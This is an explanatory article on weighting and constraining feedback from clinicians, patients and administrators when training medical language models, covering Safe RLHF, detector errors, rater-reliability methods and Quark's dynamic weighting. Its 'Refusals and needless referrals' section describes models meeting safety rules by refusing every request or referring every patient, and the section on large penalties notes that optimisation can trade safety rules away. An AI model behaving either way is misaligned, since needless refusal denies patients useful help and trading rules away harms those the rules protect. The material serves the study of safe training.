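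The multilingual project *CURE-Med* gives a weight of 0.65 to medical correctness, 0.30 to answering in the language of the question and 0.05 to format. With full marks for format, a fully correct answer in the wrong language earns 0.70, while a half-correct answer in the right language earns 0.675. The first answer is more medically accurate, but it may be useless to a patient who can't read it.

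The version with seven billion parameters answered 54.4% of questions correctly, up from 29.6% for the original model, and used the right language 85.2% of the time, up from 25.4%. Most of the gain came from training on worked examples, which alone brought the scores to 50.0% and 83.5%. Reinforcement learning with the weighted reward then added about four points to accuracy and two to correct language use.

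None of these weights represents how much a group's opinion counts. A weight of 0.65 for correctness doesn't give clinicians 65% of the influence, because a language model judges correctness and patients want correct answers too. Likewise, a formula calculates readability without using patients' reports of whether they understood. Chakraborty and colleagues do combine the preferences of groups, but the people in them were simulated and the task wasn't medical.

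## Which requirements should be limits instead of weights?

A limit is a fixed rule that an answer must pass before any weights apply. Limits can protect clinical validity as well as legal duties, so that an answer can't make up for being medically worse by being clear and reassuring. The table applies several limits to the three warfarin replies. If more than one passes, the hospital sends the one with the highest total from patients and administrators.

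| Minimum scores | Replies that pass | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians 0.8 | A | A |
| Clinicians 0.6 | A and B | B, by 1.35 to 0.90 |
| Clinicians 0.6, administrators 0.5 | A | A |
| Clinicians 0.6, administrators 0.6 | None | None |

The threshold now determines which response wins, as the weights did before. Raising the clinical minimum from 0.6 to 0.8 switches the winner from B to A, just as giving clinicians more than 53% of the weight would. The administrators' minimum of 0.5 excludes B, which falls short by 0.05, even though patients prefer B to A by 0.50. Adding a minimum of 0.5 for patients as well would leave no response to send.

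A minimum on a rating scale is therefore about as arbitrary as a weight. A limit is easier to defend when it is a specific rule about what a reply says. Suppose the hospital requires that a reply never tell a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen, and that it mention the risk of bleeding. All three replies meet the first requirement and only C fails the second, so B wins without anyone having to choose between 0.6 and 0.8.

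### Filtering and priority ordering

The simplest way to apply a limit is to filter finished answers. The model drafts several replies, a checker removes any that break a limit, and the hospital sends the best of the rest. If none passes, the question goes to a nurse. The hospital can change a limit without retraining the model, but the model doesn't learn to write better drafts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a related method that adjusts the trade-off between reward and harm as the model writes, without changing the model itself.

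Strict priority ordering compares answers on the most important score first and uses the next score only to break ties. If clinicians come first, A beats B, and would still win if clinicians preferred it by only 0.01. Exact ties are rare with finely graded scores, so the groups lower in the order would rarely affect the result. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) cites earlier work by Wray and colleagues that allows a specified loss on the higher priority. With a tolerance of 0.25, A and B would count as equally good for clinicians, and B would win on the patients' score.

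Another solution is to make the top priority a count of serious errors, since most decent answers will tie at zero. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) always ranks the medical answer with fewer safety violations, such as severe fabrications or toxic advice, higher. A weighted score for accuracy and completeness breaks ties, followed by bonus points for qualities such as empathy. A language model drafted the criteria for each question, and medical professionals corrected batches of 500, which then served as examples for later drafts. Training a small open model with the resulting reward model raised safety compliance by 21.7% and overall accuracy by 22.3% on a 795-question test annotated by licensed physicians. Putting safety first evidently didn't prevent the answers from improving in other ways.

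### Training under a limit

Developers can also train the model to stay within the limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method for language models in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers labeled each answer as safe or unsafe, then said separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful. The researchers trained a reward model on helpfulness and a cost model on harm. A cost above zero means the answer is harmful.

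Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. Training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

where λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, sets the price of harm. After each training step, the algorithm also updates λ. In the simplest version, which Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, uses, the rule is

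new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − limit)

and λ can't fall below zero. Suppose a dangerous reply costs 1, any other reply costs 0, and the hospital sets the limit at 0.02, or 2% of replies. If λ is 1, the step size is 0.5 and 12% of replies are dangerous, the new λ is 1 + 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.02), or 1.05. It keeps rising for as long as the model breaks the limit. If the rate later drops to 1%, the next update lowers λ by 0.005. At any moment the model is still training on a weighted sum, but the hospital chooses how much harm to accept and the algorithm finds the weight.

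Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The drop can't all be attributed to the limit, because each round also used new feedback, and the later rounds added questions written to provoke harmful answers. A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. In GPT-4's evaluations, even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training.

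The crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (62%). This is another reason to ask clinicians and patients different questions.

In medicine, *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) tested a similar limit on a system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The limit cut guideline violations from 13.1% to 5.3%, below the clinicians' own 7.9%. The system's estimated benefit to patients fell slightly, from 0.679 to 0.662, though this estimate comes from past hospital records, not from treating patients. These violations, such as giving high doses of a blood-pressure drug before enough fluid, are also easier to define than misleading sentences.

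A rising λ sometimes has no effect. In Han's experiments, the reward for an answer to a harmful request was 1 − (1 + λ) × the estimated probability of harm. GRPO divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation, and both are proportional to 1 + λ, so λ cancels out. λ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the model any safer. Normalising the reward and the penalty separately before applying λ solves the problem.

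### Why a large penalty isn't enough

In many medical systems, a safety rule is described as absolute but enforced in training with a large penalty. Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that hard clinical exclusions should not exist only as large negative rewards, because "optimization can trade them away".

Geng and colleagues' training formula shows how this can happen. They rank answers by strict priority, but training needs a single number, so for each violation they subtract a penalty at least as large as the highest score an answer can earn. If both are 1.2, an answer that earns the highest score but has one violation ends up with zero, the same as a safe answer with no merit.

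But the model learns a general way of answering rather than a single answer. Suppose detailed replies earn 1.0 and contain a dangerous error 5% of the time, while brief replies earn 0.8 and never do. With a penalty of 1.2, detailed replies average 1.0 − 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.94, so training favours them unless the model learns to recognise which ones are dangerous. The penalty would have to exceed 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 to reverse this. If only 1% of detailed replies contained such errors, it would have to exceed 20. Rarer errors need larger penalties, and very large penalties make training unstable. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which trains AI agents for general practice, caps λ at 6 for this reason and acknowledges that the cap removes any hard guarantee.

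Some developers use a veto instead. *Doctor-R1* (2025), a medical dialogue system, checks for critical failures first and calculates the weighted score only if there are none. A reply that fails still only receives a fixed penalty. *CARE* (2026), a general training method, multiplies the whole score by zero if an answer breaks any hard rule. This prevents high marks elsewhere from offsetting the violation, but it also gives a dangerous answer the same score as a harmless one that meets none of the criteria. If every draft breaks a rule, all of them score zero and the model can't learn which was least bad. Neither method prevents the trained model from breaking a rule later.

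Zhao objects to relying on penalties alone and suggests that clinical systems may also need checks on individual actions and the authority of a clinician. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a tutor for medical students, uses both penalties and checks. Its "absolute red line" is a large negative reward during training, and a separate review checks each draft for factual and safety problems before the student sees it. The hospital could likewise train its model with a penalty and also block any reply that recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin.

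### When an average hides a violation

A limit on the average still allows individual violations. If a hospital sends 10,000 replies a month and allows 1% to be dangerous, 100 patients could receive dangerous advice within the limit. The errors could also be concentrated in one area. If 3% of questions concerned drug interactions, a third of the answers to them could be dangerous without the overall rate exceeding 1%. Separate limits for high-risk topics would reveal this concentration.

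Very safe answers can also offset harmful ones when a limit applies to the average cost. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. They instead count every negative cost as zero, which raises the average to 2.5, above the limit. On one model, 96.08% of answers met the safety requirement with this method, compared with 90.58% under Safe RLHF.

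Those figures came from the same cost model that guided the training. On a different set of questions, GPT-4 rated only 72.03% of the new method's answers as safe, and 51.16% of Safe RLHF's. Both measures favour the new method, but they give very different estimates of how safe it is.

Later work has tried to strengthen the average limit in other ways:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a probabilistic one.
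- *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the full range of costs with that of a reference model. At every level of harm, the trained model should be no more likely than the reference to exceed it. This protects against rare, severe harm, but only as well as the reference does.
- Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing λ with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average is over the limit. They prove that an ideally trained model would exceed the limit by no more than the maximum reward divided by the penalty. With a maximum reward of 1, keeping the excess below 0.01 would take a penalty of 100, but in practice they use a moderate one.

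Pandit and colleagues apply the limit to the average because a limit on every possible answer would make training depend on the single worst one. This is reasonable for training, but it means the hospital needs a filter or a human reviewer if even one violation would be unacceptable.

### When the detector is wrong

Training and filtering both depend on detecting violations, and learned detectors make mistakes. Dai and colleagues' cost model correctly classified about 96% of answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but about 85% in the next two.

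Pandit and colleagues trace some of these errors to the cost model's training, which uses both safety labels and comparisons of which answer is more harmful. Five answers to one question have five labels but ten comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and lead the model to mark a safe answer as unsafe because the others are safer. The model also reacted to alarming words, and marked as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. A medical detector with the same weakness might flag reply B for containing "serious bleeding", even though the patient needs that warning. Pandit and colleagues trained their own detector only on safe-or-unsafe labels, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

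Even a fairly accurate detector can overstate the violation rate when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are dangerous, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of dangerous replies and 90% of safe ones. It flags 18 dangerous replies and 98 safe ones, so the measured violation rate is 11.6%, although the true rate is 2%. If the limit were 5%, the penalty weight λ would keep rising even though the model was already well within the limit.

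Han observed this kind of failure in models that read both images and text. The system had two limits of 10% each, one on harmful answers and one on refusals of harmless requests. On labelled examples, the detector estimated the refusal rate at 18% when it was 2%. Training therefore pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm. Harmful answers on new questions fell only from 8.9% without limits to 7.6% with them. After Han corrected the detector's average, using about 200 labelled answers for each thing it measured, harmful answers fell to 4.8%.

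A detector can be good at ranking answers by risk and still get the overall rate of risky answers wrong. Before setting a limit, a hospital that uses one should have clinicians label a sample of the model's replies and use the labels to correct the detector's average.

### Refusals and needless referrals

A model can satisfy almost any safety rule by saying nothing useful. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can get full marks for avoiding harm by refusing every request. The equivalent in health care is to refer every patient to a doctor, as reply C does. Reply C passes if the only limit is on harmful statements.

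Each additional limit makes needless referrals more likely. If a hospital sets ten independent limits and a good reply has a 95% chance of passing each, only about 60% of good replies will pass them all, and the rest will be replaced with referrals.

One precaution is to treat a dangerous omission as a violation, so that C fails for leaving out the bleeding risk. Another is to limit needless referrals, much as Han limits refusals. Even with that limit, wrongful refusals in Han's tests rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on one set of 100 harmless requests, though they stayed at or below 2% on a set of 400.

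*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical language model, reverses the usual order of training by putting task performance before factual accuracy. The penalty for false claims increases as the answer's score on the medical task rises from 0.75 to 0.95. The aim is to teach the model to reason competently before penalizing its errors in full. This may discourage empty answers, but it also reduces the penalty for false claims in poor answers. That could be acceptable early in training if a strict filter checks the finished model's replies.

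### Turning clinicians' judgement into criteria

Clinicians have to put their judgement into words before a hospital can set a definite limit. ClinAlign, in which 111 physicians compared answers and corrected rubrics, shows how much work this takes. Lyu and colleagues report that for 75% of the questions, two physicians approved the rubric after one round of revision. The rest took two or three rounds.

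The physicians' corrections brought a modest improvement over the uncorrected drafts, which already reflected the physicians' majority choices. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the small model scored 22.9% after training on the corrected rubrics and 21.2% after training on the uncorrected drafts. On the full benchmark, the corrections raised the score from 46.9% to 51.0%. But on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model trained on corrected rubrics scored lower, at 81.7% compared with 85.3%.

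The general principles that Lyu and colleagues distilled from the rubrics did slightly better on the hardest questions, at 24.4%. Using them to write rubrics for thousands more questions raised the score to 27.2%, and a larger model trained the same way reached 33.4%.

ClinAlign's rubrics, however, work as weights rather than limits. The instructions for drafting them ask for criteria in "positive, additive form", so an answer that omits an urgent warning loses points but can recover them elsewhere. A hospital could make some criteria mandatory, but it should be selective because physicians often disagree. All three physicians preferred the same answer in only 55.2% of pairs, and their overall agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A criterion should remain additive if physicians can't agree that it is essential.

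*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses much less of clinicians' time. Experts help define and check general standards for different medical fields and situations. Language models then write the questions and detailed criteria, and score answers of good, medium and poor quality. The poor answers contain deliberate faults, such as omitting a drug interaction.

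The reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, or vector, and does the same for a written description of each quality, such as medication safety. The answer's score for that quality is how far its vector extends in the direction of the description's vector:

score = (answer vector · description vector) / length of description vector

Training uses the Bradley–Terry penalty for each pair of answers, plus a geometric term that is meant to keep the medium answer's score between the other two:

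(penalty for good vs poor − penalty for good vs medium − penalty for medium vs poor)²

For a given gap between the good and poor answers, this term is smallest when the medium answer scores halfway between them. With a gap of 4, the term is 0.06 at the halfway point and 0.48 if the medium answer scores the same as the poor one.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on its hardest questions, which Jin and colleagues describe as relative gains of 45% and 85% over the original model. They also report using less than a tenth of the usual expert labour. They say the geometric term works much better than conventional training but give no figures for that comparison, so the gains could have come mainly from the training data.

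During training, the method adds up the scores for the different qualities, so good communication can compensate for poor medication safety. It sets no limit on answers, despite the word "constraints" in the title. The reward model scores each quality separately, though, so a hospital could require a minimum score for medication safety and add up only the other scores. Clinicians would first need to check which real answers fall above and below that minimum, because the reward model learned from scores that language models produced.

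## Should the more reliable group count for more?

Even with limits on which answers a hospital may send, stakeholder weights determine which of the permitted answers the model learns to prefer. These weights can be based on how often each group is right. If a question has a correct answer and raters make mistakes independently, an exact formula gives the weights.

### The log-odds rule

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that the best way to combine votes on a two-option question is to add them up, giving each rater

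weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the rater is right. An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, 0.7 gives 0.85, and 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, gives zero. A rater who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, because the opposite of what they choose is right 90% of the time.

Suppose a specialist with an accuracy of 0.9 considers a reply about warfarin safe, and two reviewers with accuracies of 0.7 consider it dangerous. The specialist's weight of 2.20 exceeds the reviewers' combined 1.69, so the specialist prevails. If the reply was equally likely to be safe or dangerous beforehand, the specialist's vote multiplies the odds that it is safe by 9, and each reviewer's vote divides them by 7/3. That leaves odds of 1.65 to 1, or a 62% chance that the specialist is right. The logarithm turns this multiplication into addition. A third such reviewer would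 cut the chance to 41% and reverse the decision.

If the three votes count equally, the majority is right 87% of the time, while the specialist alone is right 90% of the time.

*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that with only two voters, the rule always follows the more accurate one, however small the gap. If clinicians and patients each had one vote on whether replies were safe, and clinicians were more accurate, the patients' vote would never change a decision. With many voters, the less accurate group can win. Eleven patients who are each right 55% of the time have a combined weight of 2.21, just enough to outvote a physician who is right 90% of the time.

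Eleven patients who agree provide much more evidence than one if their errors are independent. But if they all believe that ibuprofen must be harmless because shops sell it without a prescription, their eleven votes are worth little more than one. Physicians who trained on the same guidelines can share mistakes too. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) single out independence as the assumption that truly restricts weighted majority voting.

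A hospital also has to estimate each rater's accuracy, often from a small sample. A clinician who answered all five test questions correctly would have an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a less extreme rule, in which the weight is the estimated accuracy minus 0.5. The specialist would then get 0.4 and the reviewers 0.2 each, so the vote would be tied. This rule is less likely to give too much weight to a rater who scored well by luck, but it also gives less weight to a real expert.

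### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Most health advice has no answer key, but agreement between raters contains some of the same information. In Lyu and colleagues' study, two physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs. If each physician is right with probability p and they err independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 0.70 is consistent with an accuracy of either about 0.82 or about 0.18. The hospital can't tell from agreement alone whether both physicians are usually right or usually wrong, so it has to assume that they do better than chance.

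Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for raters who differ in accuracy. They had patient records in mind, where observers make errors and nobody knows the true answer. The method works as follows:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate how often each rater is right.
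3. Use those accuracies to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three physicians match the initial majority vote on 90%, 80% and 60% of questions. Their weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. On a question where the last two outvoted the first, the method gives the first physician a 60% chance of being right. The next round credits that physician with more correct answers and the other two with fewer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which presents software for the method, applies it to anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists rating teeth.

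The full method estimates each type of error separately, which could matter a great deal for patients' feedback. Suppose a patient objects to 30% of dangerous answers and 2% of safe ones. The patient is 15 times as likely to object to a dangerous answer as to a safe one, so an objection gets a weight of 2.71. Silence is only 1.4 times as likely for a safe answer as for a dangerous one, so it gets a weight of 0.34. If dangerous and safe answers were equally common, the patient's overall accuracy would be 64%, and the simple formula would give both responses a weight of 0.58. The hospital would then largely ignore the patient's objections, even though they are the most useful part of the feedback.

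*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this difference in a simulation with 1,500 items and 12 raters, ranging from experts to some who did worse than chance. Dawid and Skene's method beat a majority vote by six to seven percentage points, while giving each rater a single weight barely helped. When raters missed problems more often than they raised false alarms, the method's lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points.

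Accuracy also depends on the topic. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) therefore models reliability as varying from question to question. A cardiologist's opinion might deserve a high weight on warfarin and an ordinary one on skin rashes. However, estimating a separate accuracy for each topic takes many more labels.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapted Dawid and Skene's method to train language models. On a dataset with 227 raters, the average reliability was 0.65. Choosing at random between the first answer, the second answer and a tie would give 0.33. The method classed 29% of pairs as ties and left them out of training. When all raters counted equally, 12% of pairs were classed as ties. The method also gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. If five raters are equally reliable, a unanimous verdict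 counts about 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split.

The resulting models did better than conventionally trained ones in 32 of 36 comparisons on automated tests of general chat, mostly by less than three percentage points. But the lowest reliability scores went mainly to raters who had labelled too few answers for the method to estimate their accuracy properly. A specialist who can spare only an hour a month might look unreliable for the same reason.

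Raters' expertise is harder to estimate from two-option questions. *REALM* (2026) learns each rater's expertise while it trains a model. For raters with a true expertise of 0.9, it estimated values between 0.81 and 0.99 on questions with several options, but the estimate was 0.28 on a two-option test. Most preference comparisons have two options, which is one reason to let raters declare a tie.

### When the majority decides who is reliable

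Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build reliability into the Bradley–Terry model by giving each rater a trust value:

P(rater prefers 1 to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(trust × (s₁ − s₂)))

A positive trust value counts a rater's choice as evidence that the chosen response is better, zero ignores the choice, and a negative value counts it as evidence that the chosen response is worse. Training fits the trust values and the scores together. But reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't determine which version is correct.

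When raters disagree, the training procedure favours the majority. It always learned the correct scores in 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one who tended to choose the worse option, but it never did when only one rater was reliable and the other three tended to choose the worse option.

This method could seriously distort the reward model if a hospital applied it to all its raters at once. Suppose patients outnumber clinicians three to one and consistently prefer short replies, while clinicians prefer thorough ones. The method could give clinicians negative trust, so each time a clinician chose a thorough reply, the reward for thoroughness would fall. This could happen even if the clinicians made no mistakes, because people who disagree with the majority may be applying different criteria.

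Reliability is safer to estimate within one group and for one kind of question, such as clinicians judging whether a dose is correct. The majority can still be wrong, so clinicians should check a sample of its judgments against medical evidence.

### When a difference isn't an error

The log-odds rule fits disagreements about fact easily, but not those about wording or values. It can fit wording if the question is whether a particular patient will understand an answer, but the most reliable rater is then a different person than for questions of fact, as these invented accuracies show.

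| Rater | Is the advice safe? | Weight | Will this patient understand it? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Patient | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

If the hospital gave each group one weight based on its medical accuracy, physicians could overrule a patient who said she couldn't follow reply A.

The rule doesn't fit differences in values, because Nitzan and Paroush assumed that people have the same objective and differ only in their ability to see how to achieve it. Suppose 80 physicians and 20 patients vote on many choices like the one between the cholesterol pill and the injection, and the majority usually favours the injection. The rule would treat siding with the majority as being right. At the rates estimated from Zhang and colleagues' results, physicians do so 66% of the time and get a weight of 0.66, while patients do so 40% of the time and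 get a weight of −0.41. A patient's wish to avoid injections would therefore count as evidence for giving them.

Clinicians have seen which choices patients come to regret, which could still be a reason to give their views on values extra weight. But this relies on clinicians predicting what patients will want later, and a hospital can check those predictions by asking the patients. Xiang and colleagues' results on drug costs suggest that clinicians don't always judge patients' wishes well.

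Not every patient's choice reflects a settled value, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the assumption that combining the views of raters who disagree recovers a true signal. Some people have stable preferences, others form weak ones in response to the question, and others have none. A hospital could check for stability, without treating physicians' preferences as the standard, by asking patients the same question again a few weeks later. If their answers change at random, it is reasonable to give them less weight.

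### PiPrO: learning how much to trust each group

PiPrO, the simulation by Templin and colleagues, tests whether a system can learn the weights of two groups from their feedback. It has 10,000 simulated cases, each with an outcome to predict, such as whether a patient will take their medication. Each case comes with two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. One represents a community view of the case and the other a physician's view, and both come from text generated by the language model Llama 3.1. A small network scores each embedding, and the system combines the scores:

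combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The system then converts the combined score into a predicted probability. Only the community view counts when α is 1, and only the physician's counts when α is 0.

Simulated community labels cover every case, but the simulation flips some of them at random. Simulated physician labels cover only a random sample of cases at each training step, and the simulation sets some of them to "will take the medication" regardless of the true outcome.

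The network learns to predict the true outcomes, and after 100 passes through the data, α also starts to change. The algorithm tries different values of α and favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward measures how well the system's predictions agree with each group's labels, with the two groups again weighted by α. A mild penalty discourages extreme values of α.

The learned α fell as the community labels became noisier, rose as the physician labels became more biased, and stayed near 0.5 when both were poor. In one set of runs, the average squared error of the predictions fell from about 0.16 to 0.02 during training.

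But the learned α often did not give the best predictions. When Templin and colleagues fixed α at a range of values, the error was lowest between about 0.4 and 0.6 in all four conditions. The learned α tended to move close to 0 or 1 when only one group's labels were poor. With perfectly clean labels from both groups, it rose almost to 1, which left physicians with hardly any influence.

Rewarding agreement can produce this result. Suppose the predictions match the community's labels 90% of the time and the physicians' labels 88% of the time. Weighting the groups equally (α = 0.5) gives a reward of 0.89, and putting all the weight on the community (α = 1) gives 0.90. The reward keeps rising as weight moves to the group with higher agreement, so even a small difference can push α to the end of its range unless the penalty stops it. With clean labels, the community may have had higher agreement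 because its labels covered every case.

Prediction error is different because the two views' mistakes can cancel. If the community view overestimates a probability by 0.2 and the physician view underestimates it by 0.2, an equal blend is exactly right. Flipping the community's labels also left the community embeddings unchanged, which may explain why a balanced blend still predicted best when the labels were noisy. Similarly, a hospital could reasonably distrust patients' thumbs-up ratings and still need the information in their messages.

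PiPrO is only weak evidence about how to weight real feedback. No real patients or physicians took part, and the simulation had no administrators. PiPrO also predicts outcomes rather than writing text, and it learned from the true outcome of every training case, whereas a hospital has no record of an explanation's true quality. It uses the same α for every case, so it can't rely on physicians for safety and patients for clarity. A hospital that has outcome data, such as whether patients took their medication, should choose the weight that best predicts those outcomes in new cases rather than the one that produces the most agreement.

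### Likes, dislikes and ties

*Quark Medical Alignment* reports that the system's developers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reviewed a random sample of users' ratings and judged 96% of the likes reasonable but only 76% of the dislikes. The system therefore uses a language model to look for the reasons behind a rating before training on it.

These percentages depend on how good the answers were to begin with, so a hospital would be wrong to treat them as accuracies in the log-odds rule, which would give a like a weight of 3.18 and a dislike 1.15. If 95% of answers deserved a like, 95% of likes given at random would also be reasonable. A dislike could then be much more informative than a like, since roughly three quarters of dislikes had a reasonable basis even though few answers were bad. A dislike that looks unreasonable to a reviewer may also reflect a real problem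 for the user, such as an answer that frightened her.

Experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs they compared, and annotators judging helpfulness also rated about half of pairs as ties. Forcing raters to choose between tied answers makes good raters look unreliable. Suppose half of all pairs are ties, and two physicians judge the other half perfectly but toss a coin on the ties. They would agree only 75% of the time, and the agreement formula would give them an accuracy of 0.85 even though neither had made a mistake. Forced choices on ties could also explain some of the disagreement among Lyu and colleagues' physicians.

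Standard training usually discards ties, but *Quark Medical Alignment* adds a penalty meant to bring tied answers' scores closer together. The formula as printed would push them apart, so it probably contains a sign error. The paper reports that using ties improved the reward model's accuracy on medical correctness by 1% to 2%. But too many ties can reduce accuracy. Adding 500 tied pairs to 3,500 comparisons from longer conversations raised accuracy on such conversations from 76.7% to 79.6%, while adding 1,000 lowered it to 74.6%.

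Ties can also reduce the need for stakeholder weights. If clinicians say two replies are equally safe and complete, the hospital can let patients choose between them without overruling anyone's medical judgement.

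## Can the weights adjust themselves during training?

PiPrO adjusted a single weight between two simulated groups. For Quark, a medical question-answering system that real people use, Alibaba tried two schemes that change the weight of every signal during training. *Quark Medical Alignment* describes both schemes and is probably the most detailed account of combining expert, user and format feedback in a health model.

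The main argument for changing the weights during training is that a fixed weight may not give a goal the intended priority, because models tend to optimize easy goals first. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and, as an easier goal, to keep its solutions short. The share of solutions over the length limit barely changed when they cut the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25.

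### The signals in Quark

Quark's rewards fall into four categories.

| Category | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|
| Correctness and helpfulness | Reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, and a program that checks claims against medical sources |
| Expert knowledge | Rubrics based on reference answers |
| User feedback | A reward model trained on likes and dislikes |
| Format | Rules and models that assess citations, tables and images |

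Experts contribute less directly to the expert rubrics than the name suggests. For simple questions, several language models write answers, and the system builds a reference answer from the points they agree on. When the models disagree, it searches medical databases. Essential points and known pitfalls count twice as much as other points. The developers chose this ratio because the rubrics then ranked about three pairs of answers correctly for each pair ranked incorrectly, compared with two when all points counted equally.

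The program that checks claims is good at confirming true ones but missed about 65% of the false ones in a test. User feedback is also noisy. Administrators provide no signal, although the format rules cover some things they might care about, such as proper citations.

### Normalising with frozen statistics

These scores come in different units, so they need normalising. Before reinforcement learning begins, Quark's developers have the starting model answer a large set of questions, and record the average and standard deviation of each score. They normalise with those same two numbers throughout training, and cut off extreme values, for example at −5 and 5.

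Freezing the average and standard deviation used to normalise scores keeps the reward for a given answer stable. Suppose honesty scores start with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An answer that scores 0.7 then earns a normalised score of 1 throughout training. If the developers recalculated the average after it had risen to 0.7, the same answer would earn zero.

The drawback of frozen statistics is that they keep magnifying a score that hardly varied at the start. Tables appeared in only about 1% of Quark's answers before the developers used reinforcement learning to encourage them. If a score were 1 for an answer with a table and 0 for any other, its starting standard deviation would be about 0.1. An answer with a table would get a normalised score of about 10, capped at 5, while one without would get −0.1. Adding a table would then count as much as raising the honesty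 score from 0 to 1. Frozen statistics put the scores on a common scale, but developers still need to check how much an answer must change to gain one unit on it.

### Forcing equal contributions

The first scheme, Equal Contribution Collaborative Optimization (ECCO), assumes that every signal should supply the same share of the total reward. It measures a signal's share as

share = (weight × average score) / sum of (weight × average score) over all signals

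and updates the weight after each step:

new weight = old weight − step size × (share − target share)

With two signals, the target is for each to supply 50% of the reward. Suppose both weights start at 1, and the average scores are 0.9 for format and 0.3 for medical reasoning. Format supplies 75% of the reward, so with a step size of 1 its weight falls to 0.75 and the weight on reasoning rises to 1.25. If the scores stayed the same, the weights would settle at 0.5 and 1.5.

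But the scores change in response to the weights. The model learns format quickly, so the scheme cuts the weight on format and raises the weight on reasoning. According to Quark's developers, the model can't yet reason well enough to benefit, so the larger weight mostly amplifies noise. Meanwhile, the model forgets the format it had learned. The format score drops, its weight goes back up, and the cycle starts again. Between steps 200 and 400 of training, the model's use of image search collapsed, and its scores for honesty and user approval fell sharply. The scheme rejected any update that would push a weight outside set bounds or that came when the total reward was negative, but these safeguards didn't prevent the swings.

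Frozen normalisation may have made the problem worse. It sets each signal's starting average to about zero, so if the scheme used normalised scores, as its description implies, the first shares were ratios of tiny numbers. Two equally weighted signals with averages of 0.02 and −0.01 would have shares of 200% and −100%. The scheme would then change the weights sharply in response to random variation.

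### Difficulty, pessimism and redundancy

The second scheme, Tri-Factor Adaptive Dynamic Weighting (TADW), drops the goal of equal shares. It gives each signal

weight = base weight × difficulty × pessimism × redundancy

and keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. The three factors are

- difficulty = e^(α × shortfall of the average score below its target)
- pessimism = e^(β × shortfall of the average confidence below 0.5)
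- redundancy = 1 / (1 + sum of the absolute correlations with the other signals)

Confidence is the score converted to a probability. The sensitivities α and β control how strongly the weight responds to a shortfall, and a signal with no shortfall gets a factor of 1. The table shows an invented signal early in training and after the model has improved. The signal has a base weight of 1, a target of 0.8 and both sensitivities set to 2.

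| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average confidence | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum of absolute correlations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difficulty | e^0.6 = 1.82 | 1 |
| Pessimism | e^0.2 = 1.22 | 1 |
| Redundancy | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weight | 1.48 | 0.67 |

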